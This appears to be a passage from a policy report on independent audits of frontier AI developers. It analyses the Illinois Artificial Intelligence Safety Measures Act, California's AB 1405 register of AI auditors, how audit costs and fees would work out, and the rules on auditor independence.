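More auditors will not help if developers don't hire them. Brundage and colleagues first suggest that insurers could increase demand by using audits to set prices and offering better terms to companies that rely on audited models. Some insurers want to exclude harm from AI from their policies, which often requires government approval. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to approve or reject these exclusions quickly, because a company that doesn't know whether its existing policy covers AI has less reason to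 buy separate AI cover or demand an audit. They expect insurance to suit accidents in the everyday use of AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing a new frontier model.

Governments also buy AI, and they could require an audit at a stated level before buying it for hospitals or defense. Investors might make a similar demand. Brundage told Kahn that AI companies planning to go public could face lawsuits if they had skipped audits and a later failure hurt the share price.

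None of these incentives would reach every developer. The authors give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not made selling to businesses a priority. A developer with few customers has little to lose if customers prefer audited models. For such companies, a law is probably the only reliable incentive. The authors suggest that legislatures could require different assurance levels from different classes of developer.

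### What AVERI's budget shows

The cost of a small expert body is easier to estimate than that of an audit. Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on policy. According to Kahn, by its launch in January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of operations.

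The $13 million budget covers two years, which comes to $6.5 million a year, or about $464,000 per staff member. That figure includes all of the institute's spending, not just salaries. The money already raised would have supported the full team for almost 14 months. The budget is a plan, not a record of actual spending, and the institute may have spent less at first, since in *The Launch of AVERI* Brundage named only six colleagues working with him at the time.

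AVERI studies how audits should work, helps to write standards and builds tools. It also planned some pilot audits with companies, but it doesn't sell audits, so its budget is weak evidence of what auditors charge. The budget is better evidence of what it costs to run a group that understands audits, which a government would need if it wanted to supervise auditors. A supervisor might cost more than AVERI because it would have extra duties, such as handling complaints and deciding whether to remove an auditor. It might cost less if the state could hire suitable people at lower salaries.

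AVERI's funding also raises questions about its independence. Its donors include foundations, individuals, current and former employees of frontier developers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards and would benefit from audits that check compliance with them. Brundage says no donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered the institute free use of their models. These interests matter less for a research institute than for an auditor, so they would matter more if AVERI's pilots led to regular audits.

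AVERI also helps train newcomers. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* lists Brundage and AVERI's director of standards as mentors in a research training program, with an hour or two of individual meetings each week. This kind of teaching can produce good researchers, but only a few at a time.

### Keeping audits from becoming checklists

Brundage and colleagues share critics' worry that audited companies will learn to satisfy the checklist without becoming any safer. Once a test score decides whether a company passes, the company has a reason to improve the score and perhaps nothing else. A detailed checklist could also be out of date before anyone used it, since committees can take years to revise a standard.

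They would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests, follow up unexpected findings and attack the safeguards as a criminal might. But Brundage also wants much more detail than there is in AEF-1, the evaluators' first common standard. He calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a "gold standard" that would settle practical matters, such as when auditors may see information about training and whether they should use company-issued laptops.

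Giving auditors more freedom makes their reports harder to compare and could let a developer shop around for a lenient auditor. To address this, the paper proposes a supervisor modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects the auditors of public companies. The supervisor could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the two agree. It could also fine bad auditors or revoke their credentials.

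Supervision would probably help, but the PCAOB's record is a reason for modest expectations. By the paper's own account, PCAOB inspections have repeatedly found financial auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail, so decades of supervision have not cured the problem. Repeating audits would also be expensive. If the supervisor repeated one AAL-2 audit in ten, at about $1.13 million each, it would add roughly $113,000 to the average cost of an audit.

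### Secrets and the work still needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4

Developers have a good reason to resist deep audits, since an auditor who sees how a company trains its models could leak very valuable information. An auditor with several clients might also carry ideas from one to another, even by accident. Privacy law or export controls may also restrict who can see some of the information.

Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already manage this. Companies planning a merger let selected outsiders read confidential files in a restricted online data room and keep them out of commercial decisions. An AI developer could do the same, or divide the work so that no auditor learns everything. Auditors who broke the rules would face legal claims and professional penalties. These measures should be enough for much of AAL-2, though they require more lawyers and equipment and cause delays.

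Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them and make the test useless. Before the paper appeared, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried software and secure chips that protected both sides' secrets, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. There has been progress since. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes researchers at Google DeepMind as saying that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But AAL-3 requires letting an auditor inspect a company's training records without learning its methods, which is harder than hiding test questions.

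AAL-3 and AAL-4 also require auditors to establish that nothing important is missing. The paper proposes detailed records of how a company used its computing power, so that a large hidden training run would leave a gap. It also calls for research on zero-knowledge proofs, cryptography that lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the data behind it. These proofs currently need too much computing power to be practical at this scale.

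A simpler option for continuous monitoring is to place auditors inside the company with an employee's access, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Anthropic has since given METR this kind of access. Placing auditors this way could begin sooner than a system based on new cryptography, but it requires someone on site for months or years, drawn from the same small pool of auditors.

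Even very good records would not capture everything. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick, or switch off a safety filter in seconds. The paper therefore recommends rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers as well as better technology. It also calls for the leading developers to start pilot audits at AAL-3 before anyone needs to rely on one.

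## Illinois: a yearly audit that the developer buys

On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, making Illinois the first US state to require audits of frontier AI developers. The bill had passed the state senate 52–5 and the house 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Act doesn't use Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, but most audits under it will probably be narrower than AAL-2 because auditors mainly have to check whether a company follows its own safety rules.

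### Who needs an audit, and from when

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small AI laboratory inside a large group therefore qualifies on the group's revenue. A well-funded laboratory with few customers may fall outside the Act, as Safe Superintelligence presumably does because it sells so little.

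The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Suppose Larkfield already has a frontier model and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and the duty begins on April 1. It gets no 90-day grace period for the safety framework that the auditor will examine.

That framework must describe how the developer handles catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten subjects,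 including tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the internal use of models. The developer writes and publishes the framework and must then comply with it.

### One audit, from hiring to filing

Larkfield chooses its own auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but no official has to check this. An accounting firm could therefore lead the audit and hire the specialists, much as Brundage has suggested. An earlier version of the bill had looser requirements for auditors. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that State Senator John Curran, a Republican, complained in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Curran became a chief co-sponsor after amendments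 on who could do the work.

Larkfield and the auditor then check for conflicts of interest. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", but the term can't include the audit fee, which the Act allows. A firm that earns half its income from auditing Larkfield therefore appears to be eligible, and one that also sells Larkfield consulting services may be too. The Act also leaves unclear whether free computing credits, such as the $400,000 that OpenAI gave METR, would count.

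Next, Larkfield must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. It may limit her notes, forbid copying, bind her to confidentiality and make her read the materials on its premises. These precautions are ordinary, but they could hinder her if there is a lot to read. METR needed AI agents to read through OpenAI's records, and an auditor who can't copy files would have to use whatever model Larkfield supplied. The Act also gives her no express right to interview staff or query the model, though she could insist on both in her contract.

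The lead auditor signs a report that must contain:

- whether Larkfield has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether Larkfield has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority
- the methods and kinds of information the auditors used
- the names of those who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts.

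Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security ("the Agency" in the Act). Larkfield makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

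State officials may ask Larkfield for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. The Act does exempt unredacted reports and auditors' working papers held by state officials from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently thought officials might obtain the full report anyway, perhaps in a lawsuit. Larkfield must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward.

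If Larkfield skips the audit, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act doesn't require an audit as deep as AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost $1 million or more. A developer that cared only about money might prefer the first fine to an audit at that price, but it would have little reason to choose the fine over a cheaper audit.

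There is no deadline for finishing the report. Larkfield must "annually retain" an auditor, so if it hired one in December 2028, it could argue that it had met the first year's duty, and the public might see nothing from the audit until well into 2029.

### Checking the records without retesting the model

The audit covers compliance with only one section of the Act, and that section deals mainly with frameworks and transparency reports. The duties to report critical incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them, although Skadden describes it as covering the Act's obligations generally.

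This is therefore mostly a compliance audit, and the auditor has no general duty to retest the model. Larkfield's transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, and the auditor can check that statement without being an evaluator herself.

The audit could extend to the model itself in one way, because the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield announces that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the auditor can't tell whether this is true without testing the model or studying somebody else's tests. However, the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so she might need only to check records of what Larkfield's staff knew at the time.

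Cooley, another law firm, reads the audit more broadly and tells clients to expect auditors to verify whether their safeguards work. That would be a better audit, but the Act's text offers little support for this reading. The best support is the assessment of internal controls, a term that the Act leaves undefined, as DLA Piper notes. In accounting, an internal control is a procedure that prevents or catches mistakes. A rule that blocks a release until an executive has read the test results would clearly be one. A filter that stops the model from answering questions about pathogens might be one too, but a cautious auditor could reasonably leave it out of the audit.

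The Act also gives developers a reason to promise less. Larkfield can be liable for breaking its own framework, and Cooley warns that the audit report may become evidence in an investigation or lawsuit. If Larkfield replaced "we will test every new model for help with biological weapons" with "we will consider appropriate tests", it would be much harder to catch in a violation. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the risk of public embarrassment offers some protection, though probably not enough.

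### Whether "generally accepted auditing standards" exist for AI safety

The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are a specific set of professional rules for planning an audit, gathering enough evidence and reporting on a company's accounts. Frontier AI safety has no equivalent set of rules. CCIA (2026), a trade association for communications and technology firms, cited the wording when it asked Pritzker to veto the bill. NetChoice (2026), another trade group, testified that these audits had no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods.

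The critics are mostly right about the state of the field, but the gap matters less when auditors check records than when they test a model. Accountants' habits of sampling, keeping working papers and seeking evidence from more than one source carry over to checking records. Accountants also have standards for checking whether a client obeyed a specified rule, as long as the rule is precise enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. "Test every model before release" meets that condition, but "apply appropriate safeguards" is too vague.

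The objection is stronger for internal controls, because an auditor needs to know what good controls at an AI developer look like, and there is little agreement on this. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, gives guidance on how to conduct an audit but not on what to expect of the company. A representative of TechNet, an industry group, told senators that private auditors would have to make highly subjective determinations, according to Capitol Wolf, and that seems correct for internal controls.

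The Act assigns no official to adopt or approve an audit standard. The first few auditors may therefore set one by custom, or a court may have to decide what the Act's words mean if the Attorney General sues over a poor audit.

### Nobody supervises the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly created no body to accredit auditors, set their fees or inspect their work. Illinois also has no register of auditors, though California's planned one may eventually help developers in Illinois find an auditor.

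A careless auditor has no state license to lose, and the Act's penalties apply only to developers. The Attorney General could sue Larkfield for never obtaining the independent audit the law requires, but that case would be difficult to make if Larkfield had hired and paid a plausible firm. The public report names the audit team and describes its methods, which gives outsiders some chance to judge the auditor, but Larkfield's redactions may hide the evidence they would need.

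### What the Agency and the Attorney General do

The Agency, whose usual work is preparing for disasters, administers the Act in consultation with the Attorney General. It has several jobs:

- It must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and a confidential channel for developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.
- It has to review developers' incident reports with the Attorney General and, from January 2029, report every year to the governor and legislature.
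- It must collect yearly disclosure statements and fees from large frontier developers, and publish a list of those that have filed.
- It must name any federal rules that could stand in for the Act, which under this law must themselves require independent audits.

The Act requires officials to review the incident reports that developers send, but it does not require them to read the audit reports. To read the audits properly, officials would need technical staff, and they would still be working from redacted copies.

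Only the Attorney General can sue for the million-dollar penalties, which go into a fund belonging to that office. After notice and a hearing, the Agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information.

There seems to be no official estimate of what this will cost. LegiScan's history of the bill, which runs to May 30, 2026, lists no fiscal note. Illinois makes appropriations in separate bills, so the Act contains no budget. The Act requires each large frontier developer to pay its "pro rata share" of the Agency's estimated cost of administration, plus any deficit from earlier years.

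The Act doesn't specify whether developers' shares are equal or depend on revenue. If the Agency hired five people at $200,000 each, including overhead, the total cost would be $1 million a year. Split equally, that would be $125,000 each for eight developers or $200,000 each for five. At those rates, the state fee would add noticeably to the cost of the audit, though none of it would pay for supervising auditors.

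### How many audits a year

Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* predicts that the direct duties will fall on "a small set of frontier developers". That set includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists among the companies that must register under New York's RAISE Act. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the New York law uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois. Google, Meta and xAI (with its affiliates) almost certainly qualify too, which would bring the total to five.

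Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have far more than enough revenue and train their own models, but it is less clear whether each has passed 10^26 operations. Including them brings the total to eight companies, which is a reasonable central guess. Large Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could raise it toward fifteen. The Act sets no minimum level of business in Illinois for the audit duty, but a state attorney general would struggle to enforce it against a company in China.

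The definitions leave some uncertainty about who counts as a frontier developer. A model's computing total includes both its original training run and later changes. A bank that slightly modified another company's frontier model probably wouldn't count, because a frontier developer has to train the model using the required computing power. But the drafting could be clearer, and a loose reading could cover dozens of such firms.

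The invented AAL-2 audit of Larkfield above gives a rough price for each Illinois audit. This estimate keeps only the 16 person-weeks for documents, eight for interviews and four for confirming which model customers receive, and allows ten for planning and the report, for a total of 38 person-weeks. At $7,700 per person-week, that is about $293,000, or roughly $300,000 with a little computing added. The table compares this with a full AAL-2 audit, at 108 person-weeks and $1.13 million, and assumes one audit per developer per year and 46 working weeks a year for each auditor.

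| Developers | Full-time auditors, records only | Yearly cost, records only | Full-time auditors, AAL-2 | Yearly cost, AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | $1.5 million | 12 | $5.7 million |
| 8 | 7 | $2.4 million | 19 | $9.0 million |
| 15 | 12 | $4.5 million | 35 | $17.0 million |

The depth of the audit affects the total slightly more than the number of developers does. Either way, the market is tiny. Most customers will enter it at the same time, because the duty starts on the same day for every developer that already qualifies.

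A small market also makes independence harder. A specialist firm would need seven equal clients to stay under the 15% limit, which would leave only one of the eight developers for all its competitors. Auditors with other lines of business therefore seem better suited to the Illinois law.

The Agency's public list should replace the guess about numbers. Developers must file disclosure statements starting January 1, 2027, a year before the audits begin.

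### The argument over cost

Opponents argued mainly that developers would have to buy audits that nobody was yet qualified to perform. The Consumer Technology Association told the bill's sponsor that companies could face significant compliance risk because there weren't enough qualified auditors. It wanted Illinois to wait and see how other states' laws worked. NetChoice's *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike the audit requirement. In earlier testimony, NetChoice had called the requirement an impossible burden and warned of penalties of up to $3 million, a figure that applies only to repeat violations.

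*Show Your Work*, a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the opponents' argument weak because the audit is fairly modest and the 2028 start leaves time to prepare. It also predicts that the law will encourage more people to become auditors and to develop the methods they need. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, which is some evidence that they consider the cost bearable. But they have already dealt with outside evaluators, so an audit would probably disrupt them less than it would a newcomer.

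The opponents have a weak case on price alone. Larkfield's staff time, at the same ratio as before, adds about $98,000 to the records-only audit, bringing the total to roughly $400,000. That is 0.08% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the smallest the Act covers. Even an AAL-2 audit, including staff time, would cost such a company less than 0.3%.

The opponents have a better case on scarcity. Developers and auditors have just under 18 months between the Act's signing and its start date, and the Act provides no money to train auditors or write a standard. The NYU center's reply depends on somebody else doing this work in time. Still, the audits need only seven full-time auditors, and experienced compliance staff could learn much of the work, which is reading and interviewing. So the supporters' position seems stronger as long as auditors mostly check records. If Illinois later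 asked them to judge whether models were safe, the opponents' objection would be much stronger.

### Preparations since the signing

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. From that date, a large frontier developer needs a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. New York has already opened a registration portal for its own law, but no form, fee schedule or rule from the Illinois agency has turned up so far, which leaves developers little time to find out what they will owe.

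Law firms have begun to prepare their clients for the audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to identify possible auditors before 2028. Cooley suggests that they review how legal privilege applies to the audit process, presumably to keep some findings out of court. Skadden suggests a trial audit before audits become compulsory. A trial would let a developer find its mistakes before it has to publish them, and would give auditors practice.

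## California's register of AI auditors and its estimated cost

AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, sets rules for AI auditors in California. It does not require anyone to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois requires developers to buy audits but does not supervise the auditors. California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the state's Department of Technology, must open a public register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering.

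The bill passed the Assembly 62–4 in June 2025. From July 2025 it spent about 13 months in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost. The committee voted 5–2 to release it without amendments, according to its *SENATE Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026* (2026). Twelve days later, the Senate rewrote much of the bill on the floor, and the only published cost estimate predates those changes.

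### Which audits the register covers

The Act covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A firm that Larkfield hires to check whether it is following its framework will have to register, but an evaluator hired to find out whether its newest model can help someone make a biological weapon probably won't, because she is testing the model rather than the company's controls. "State law" presumably means California law, so an audit under the Illinois Act wouldn't count.

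The July 2025 version of the bill was much narrower. It applied only when a California statute required an independent AI audit, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) noted that no statute did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still knew of none in August 2026, so the register might have opened with no work for the auditors on it under the old definition.

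The new definition includes voluntary audits and reaches far beyond frontier AI. A firm that checks whether an employer's hiring software complies with California's discrimination law would presumably have to register. Consultants who review how a chatbot company protects its users' privacy might have to as well.

The Act defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI on behalf of a third party, but it bars any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit. Read literally, this would stop Larkfield's internal audit team from checking the company's controls, and the team couldn't register because it doesn't work for a third party. The legislature almost certainly didn't intend this, and GovOps can clarify the rule in regulations.

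### What a registered auditor must do

An auditor registers by giving GovOps:

- its business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of its methods.

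The auditor may remove trade secrets from the operating procedure. It must report important changes within 90 days. GovOps gives each auditor a number and publishes it with the other information. The auditor must display this number in its advertising.

After each covered audit, the auditor must give the client a signed report with the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence. The report includes suggested remedies where appropriate and, if the client's own safety standards are in scope, states whether the client followed them. It must also disclose any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is a good requirement because if Larkfield picked the records and refused to let the auditor search for others, the auditor would have to say so in the report.

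But the report goes only to Larkfield. California doesn't require anyone to publish it or send a copy to GovOps, whereas Illinois developers have to publish a redacted copy of theirs. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could ask for them later.

### Independence rules

A registered auditor may not accept an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not "by itself" count as such a relationship. That wording gives GovOps some room to object when one client supplies nearly all of an auditor's income, but the Act sets no percentage threshold. It also leaves unclear whether free computing credits would disqualify an auditor.

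Auditors may not examine their own work, so a firm that designed Larkfield's procedure for approving releases could not later audit that procedure. An auditor also may not assign anyone to a Larkfield audit who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working at Larkfield in the previous 12 months.

The August 2026 rewrite greatly weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. The July 2025 version made them wait 12 months after an audit. The Act forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. A lead auditor could therefore ask Larkfield for a job a few days after signing its audit report.

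The change is defensible because California law generally protects people's freedom to change jobs, and a year's wait might discourage scarce specialists from auditing at all. But an auditor who hopes for a lucrative job with the client has a reason to be lenient, and even a three-month wait would have helped.

The rewrite also dropped a detailed confidentiality rule and an explicit ban on knowingly making material misrepresentations in a report. The practical loss is probably small, because Larkfield can put confidentiality terms in its contract and an auditor who lied would still break the Act's requirement of objective and impartial judgment.

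### Complaints, investigation and removal

GovOps must let people report misconduct through its website. It must keep each report for as long as the auditor remains registered, plus ten years, and share it with other state agencies when enforcement requires it. The Act bars auditors from stopping their employees from reporting violations or retaliating against those who do.

The July 2025 version gave GovOps no power to act on these reports itself. Under the Act, GovOps may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. It may remove an auditor from the register for a violation and refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the removal.

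Removal from the register is a serious penalty because the auditor can no longer sell covered audits in California, though it could still work in Illinois. The Act contains no fines, and removal cannot penalize a firm that never registered. The Attorney General could presumably sue such a firm under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

This system's main weakness is that it depends on complaints. The Act expressly lets GovOps investigate after it receives a report, but does not provide for routine inspections. If Larkfield hired a lenient auditor and passed, neither company would have reason to complain, and nobody outside them would have seen the audit report. An investigation would probably begin only if a worried employee at one of them came forward.

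### The special route for accountants

Accountants must register, but they can follow their own profession's rules instead of the Act's rules on independence and audit reports. This applies to people licensed by the California Board of Accountancy, some other accountants whom state law allows to practice in California, and firms with the Board's permit. They must comply with California's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and attestation standards. Attestation standards govern reports in which an accountant gives a conclusion about somebody else's claim. Their audit reports must still address the subjects the Act requires.

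The Board also handles discipline. If GovOps determines that an accountant in good standing has violated the Act, it must notify the accountant and the Board. The Board then investigates under its existing procedures and tells GovOps what it found and did. The investigation strangely comes after the determination, and in practice GovOps will probably pass on complaints that look serious. The Act leaves unclear whether GovOps could remove an accountant from the register if the Board decided to do nothing.

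It is reasonable to spare accountants two sets of rules on the same subject. Their existing rules cover independence and evidence thoroughly and require professional competence, but an accounting firm that audited Larkfield would still need technical specialists.

If the firm brought in specialist evaluators as subcontractors, its exemption might not cover them. The Act extends the exemption to a firm's partners, shareholders, owners and employees but doesn't mention subcontractors. The evaluators might therefore have to register separately and follow the ordinary rules. The mixed teams of accountants and AI safety researchers that Brundage favors could then be subject to two sets of independence rules for one audit.

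### The estimate of $5 million to $10 million

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a fiscal analysis for a hearing in August 2025, reported that GovOps expected the program to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate included:

- building a public system for enrollment and complaints
- staff for administration, IT and data management
- handling complaints, checking compliance and coordinating enforcement
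- managing the fund that would hold auditors' fees.

The committee did not divide the total among these items. At an assumed $200,000 per employee, even the lower figure would pay for 25 people, which seems like a lot of staff for a register that doesn't involve examining applicants.

Four months earlier, in its 2025 analysis for the full Assembly, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had reported the same $5 million to $10 million as the "initial costs" GovOps expected. It added that fees might cover some or all of the operating costs afterward. Over ten years, the register would cost $50 million to $100 million under the Senate's version of the estimate, and $5 million to $10 million plus operating costs under the Assembly's.

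Neither analysis explains the difference. The Senate committee described both startup and recurring costs, so it may have reported a partly one-time total as an annual cost. GovOps needs to build the platform only once, and an estimate that includes building it is probably too high for an ordinary year.

The estimate is also out of date. It priced the July 2025 version, and the August 2026 rewrite changed several of GovOps's duties.

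| Subject | July 2025 version | Act as signed | Likely effect on GovOps's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening date | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2029 | Later, but not necessarily lower |
| Audits covered | Those a California statute requires | Any audit of controls needed for compliance with state law | Higher, though more auditors would pay fees |
| Fee | Due before an auditor's first covered audit | Annual | Little change in cost, but steadier income |
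| Registration numbers | None | One for each auditor | Slightly higher |
| Misconduct reports | Keep them and share them with other agencies | May also investigate and remove auditors | Higher |
| Rulemaking | No express power | May adopt regulations and professional standards | Higher if GovOps uses the power |
| Accountants | Same treatment as other auditors | Board of Accountancy investigates them | Lower for GovOps, higher for the Board |

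There seems to be no revised estimate. The Senate's floor analyses of August 26 and 27, 2026 and the final analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection all describe the amendments but repeat the old figure. All three also still refer to the "AI Auditors Enrollment Fund", which the rewrite had renamed the AI Auditors Registration Fund. This suggests that staff copied the old estimate without asking GovOps for a new one. The appropriations committee had already finished with the bill by then.

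The rewrite probably raised the cost of a fully active program, because investigating a complaint about a bioweapons audit requires more expertise than forwarding it to another agency. But the Act says only that GovOps "may" investigate and "may" write regulations, so the agency could keep costs down by doing little of either.

### Dividing the cost among auditors

If auditors paid for the whole program in equal shares, each one's fee would be the yearly cost divided by the number of registered auditors.

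| Registered auditors | Fee if the program costs $5 million a year | Fee if it costs $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 500 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The records-only audit in the Illinois example costs about $300,000. With 25 auditors on the register, the California fee could equal most or all of the income from one such audit. With 100 auditors, an auditor who paid $50,000 and did five audits a year would have to add a much more manageable $10,000 to the price of each to recover the fee.

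Fees from frontier auditors alone could not fund the register. Under the Illinois assumptions, eight developers would spend about $2.4 million a year on records-only audits, and GovOps's estimate of the register's cost is two to four times that amount. Most of the fee income would have to come from firms that audit more ordinary AI, such as hiring tools.

High fees could also drive some auditors away, which would raise the fee for those who remain. Suppose 100 auditors each pay $50,000, and 40 leave because they do too few covered audits to justify the fee. If the program still costs $5 million, the other 60 would each have to pay about $83,000, and some of them might then leave too. Small non-profits and new firms would probably leave first, although the field needs more of both.

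The Act allows GovOps to avoid this. GovOps must set annual fees "at an amount not exceeding the reasonable costs" of running the program, but nothing in the Act requires the fees to cover those costs in full. For example, if GovOps charged 100 auditors $2,000 each, it would collect $200,000, or 4% of a $5 million budget. It would need 2,500 auditors to cover the whole budget at that price.

The Act also doesn't require every auditor to pay the same amount. If ten large accounting and consulting firms paid $320,000 each, the other 90 auditors could pay $20,000 each and the total would still be $5 million. Even $20,000 is a lot for a four-person laboratory, though, and a large firm with only a few AI clients might stop auditing AI rather than pay $320,000.

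General tax money is therefore likely to cover much of the cost, at least at first. GovOps has to build the platform before anyone can register, so fees can't pay for it in advance. The Act contains no appropriation, and GovOps can spend the fees it collects only when the legislature appropriates them. There is also a fair argument for using taxes permanently, because the public benefits from honest auditors and the profession needs supervision even if it is too small to pay for it.

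If the $5 million to $10 million is a one-time expense, the problem is mostly solved. Taxpayers could pay to build the register, and if it then cost $1 million a year to run, 100 auditors could cover that at $10,000 each. Before setting a fee, GovOps should publish a new estimate that separates startup costs from running costs.

### The opponents' objections

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, the coalition argued that the state would be requiring audits before there were agreed standards, qualified auditors or a clear system of oversight. The coalition expected the audits to be expensive and inconsistent, and complained of vague definitions and a lack of meaningful professional requirements.

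The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had pointed out that the bill didn't require anyone to have an audit. That is a good answer to the claim about mandatory audits, and it is still true of the Act. The coalition's worry is easier to understand alongside AB 1018, another Bauer-Kahan bill, which would have required audits of software that makes important decisions about people.

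The complaint about professional requirements was stronger, and the rewrite partly addressed it. An audit team must now collectively have the knowledge and skill the work requires, including any specialized expertise. However, the auditor judges whether its own team qualifies, and GovOps is unlikely to check unless somebody complains.

In *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter to the appropriations committee, the Business Software Alliance doubted that the field would be ready by 2027. It also objected that California was bypassing the international bodies that normally write technical standards, one of which had already published more than 20 standards on AI.

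The rewrite moved the start to 2029 and named the International Organization for Standardization among the bodies whose standards an auditor might use. It also requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This answers the objection, but the requirement has almost no effect where no standard exists, as in much of frontier AI safety.

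BSA would have preferred impact assessments, in which a company studies the risks of its own system. The committee replied that companies can't always be trusted to judge themselves. It cited a flight-booking program that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. The program listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive, and the airline's president defended this to Congress.

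The committee also cited a KPMG survey in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI, but this is weaker evidence because KPMG sells audits.

The Business Software Alliance still opposed the bill after the rewrite, arguing that a general-purpose framework for auditors could commit the state to audits before the legislature had identified the problem they were meant to solve. This is probably the best objection to the Act as signed, because one set of rules now covers everything from hiring software to frontier models. However, CIO Dive reported that OpenAI, which the 2025 letter lists as a member of the alliance, called California's new laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

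The California Board of Accountancy worried that audit quality would be uneven. It predicted that auditors would use different methods at very different costs, and that agencies with overlapping roles might have to spend more money coordinating their supervision. The special route for accountants addresses part of this, because accountants can keep their own rules and investigator.

But some overlap remains, because GovOps and the Board must still refer cases to each other. The published analyses don't estimate the cost of the Board's share of the work. The route may also make quality less consistent, because two auditors doing the same job can now follow different rules.

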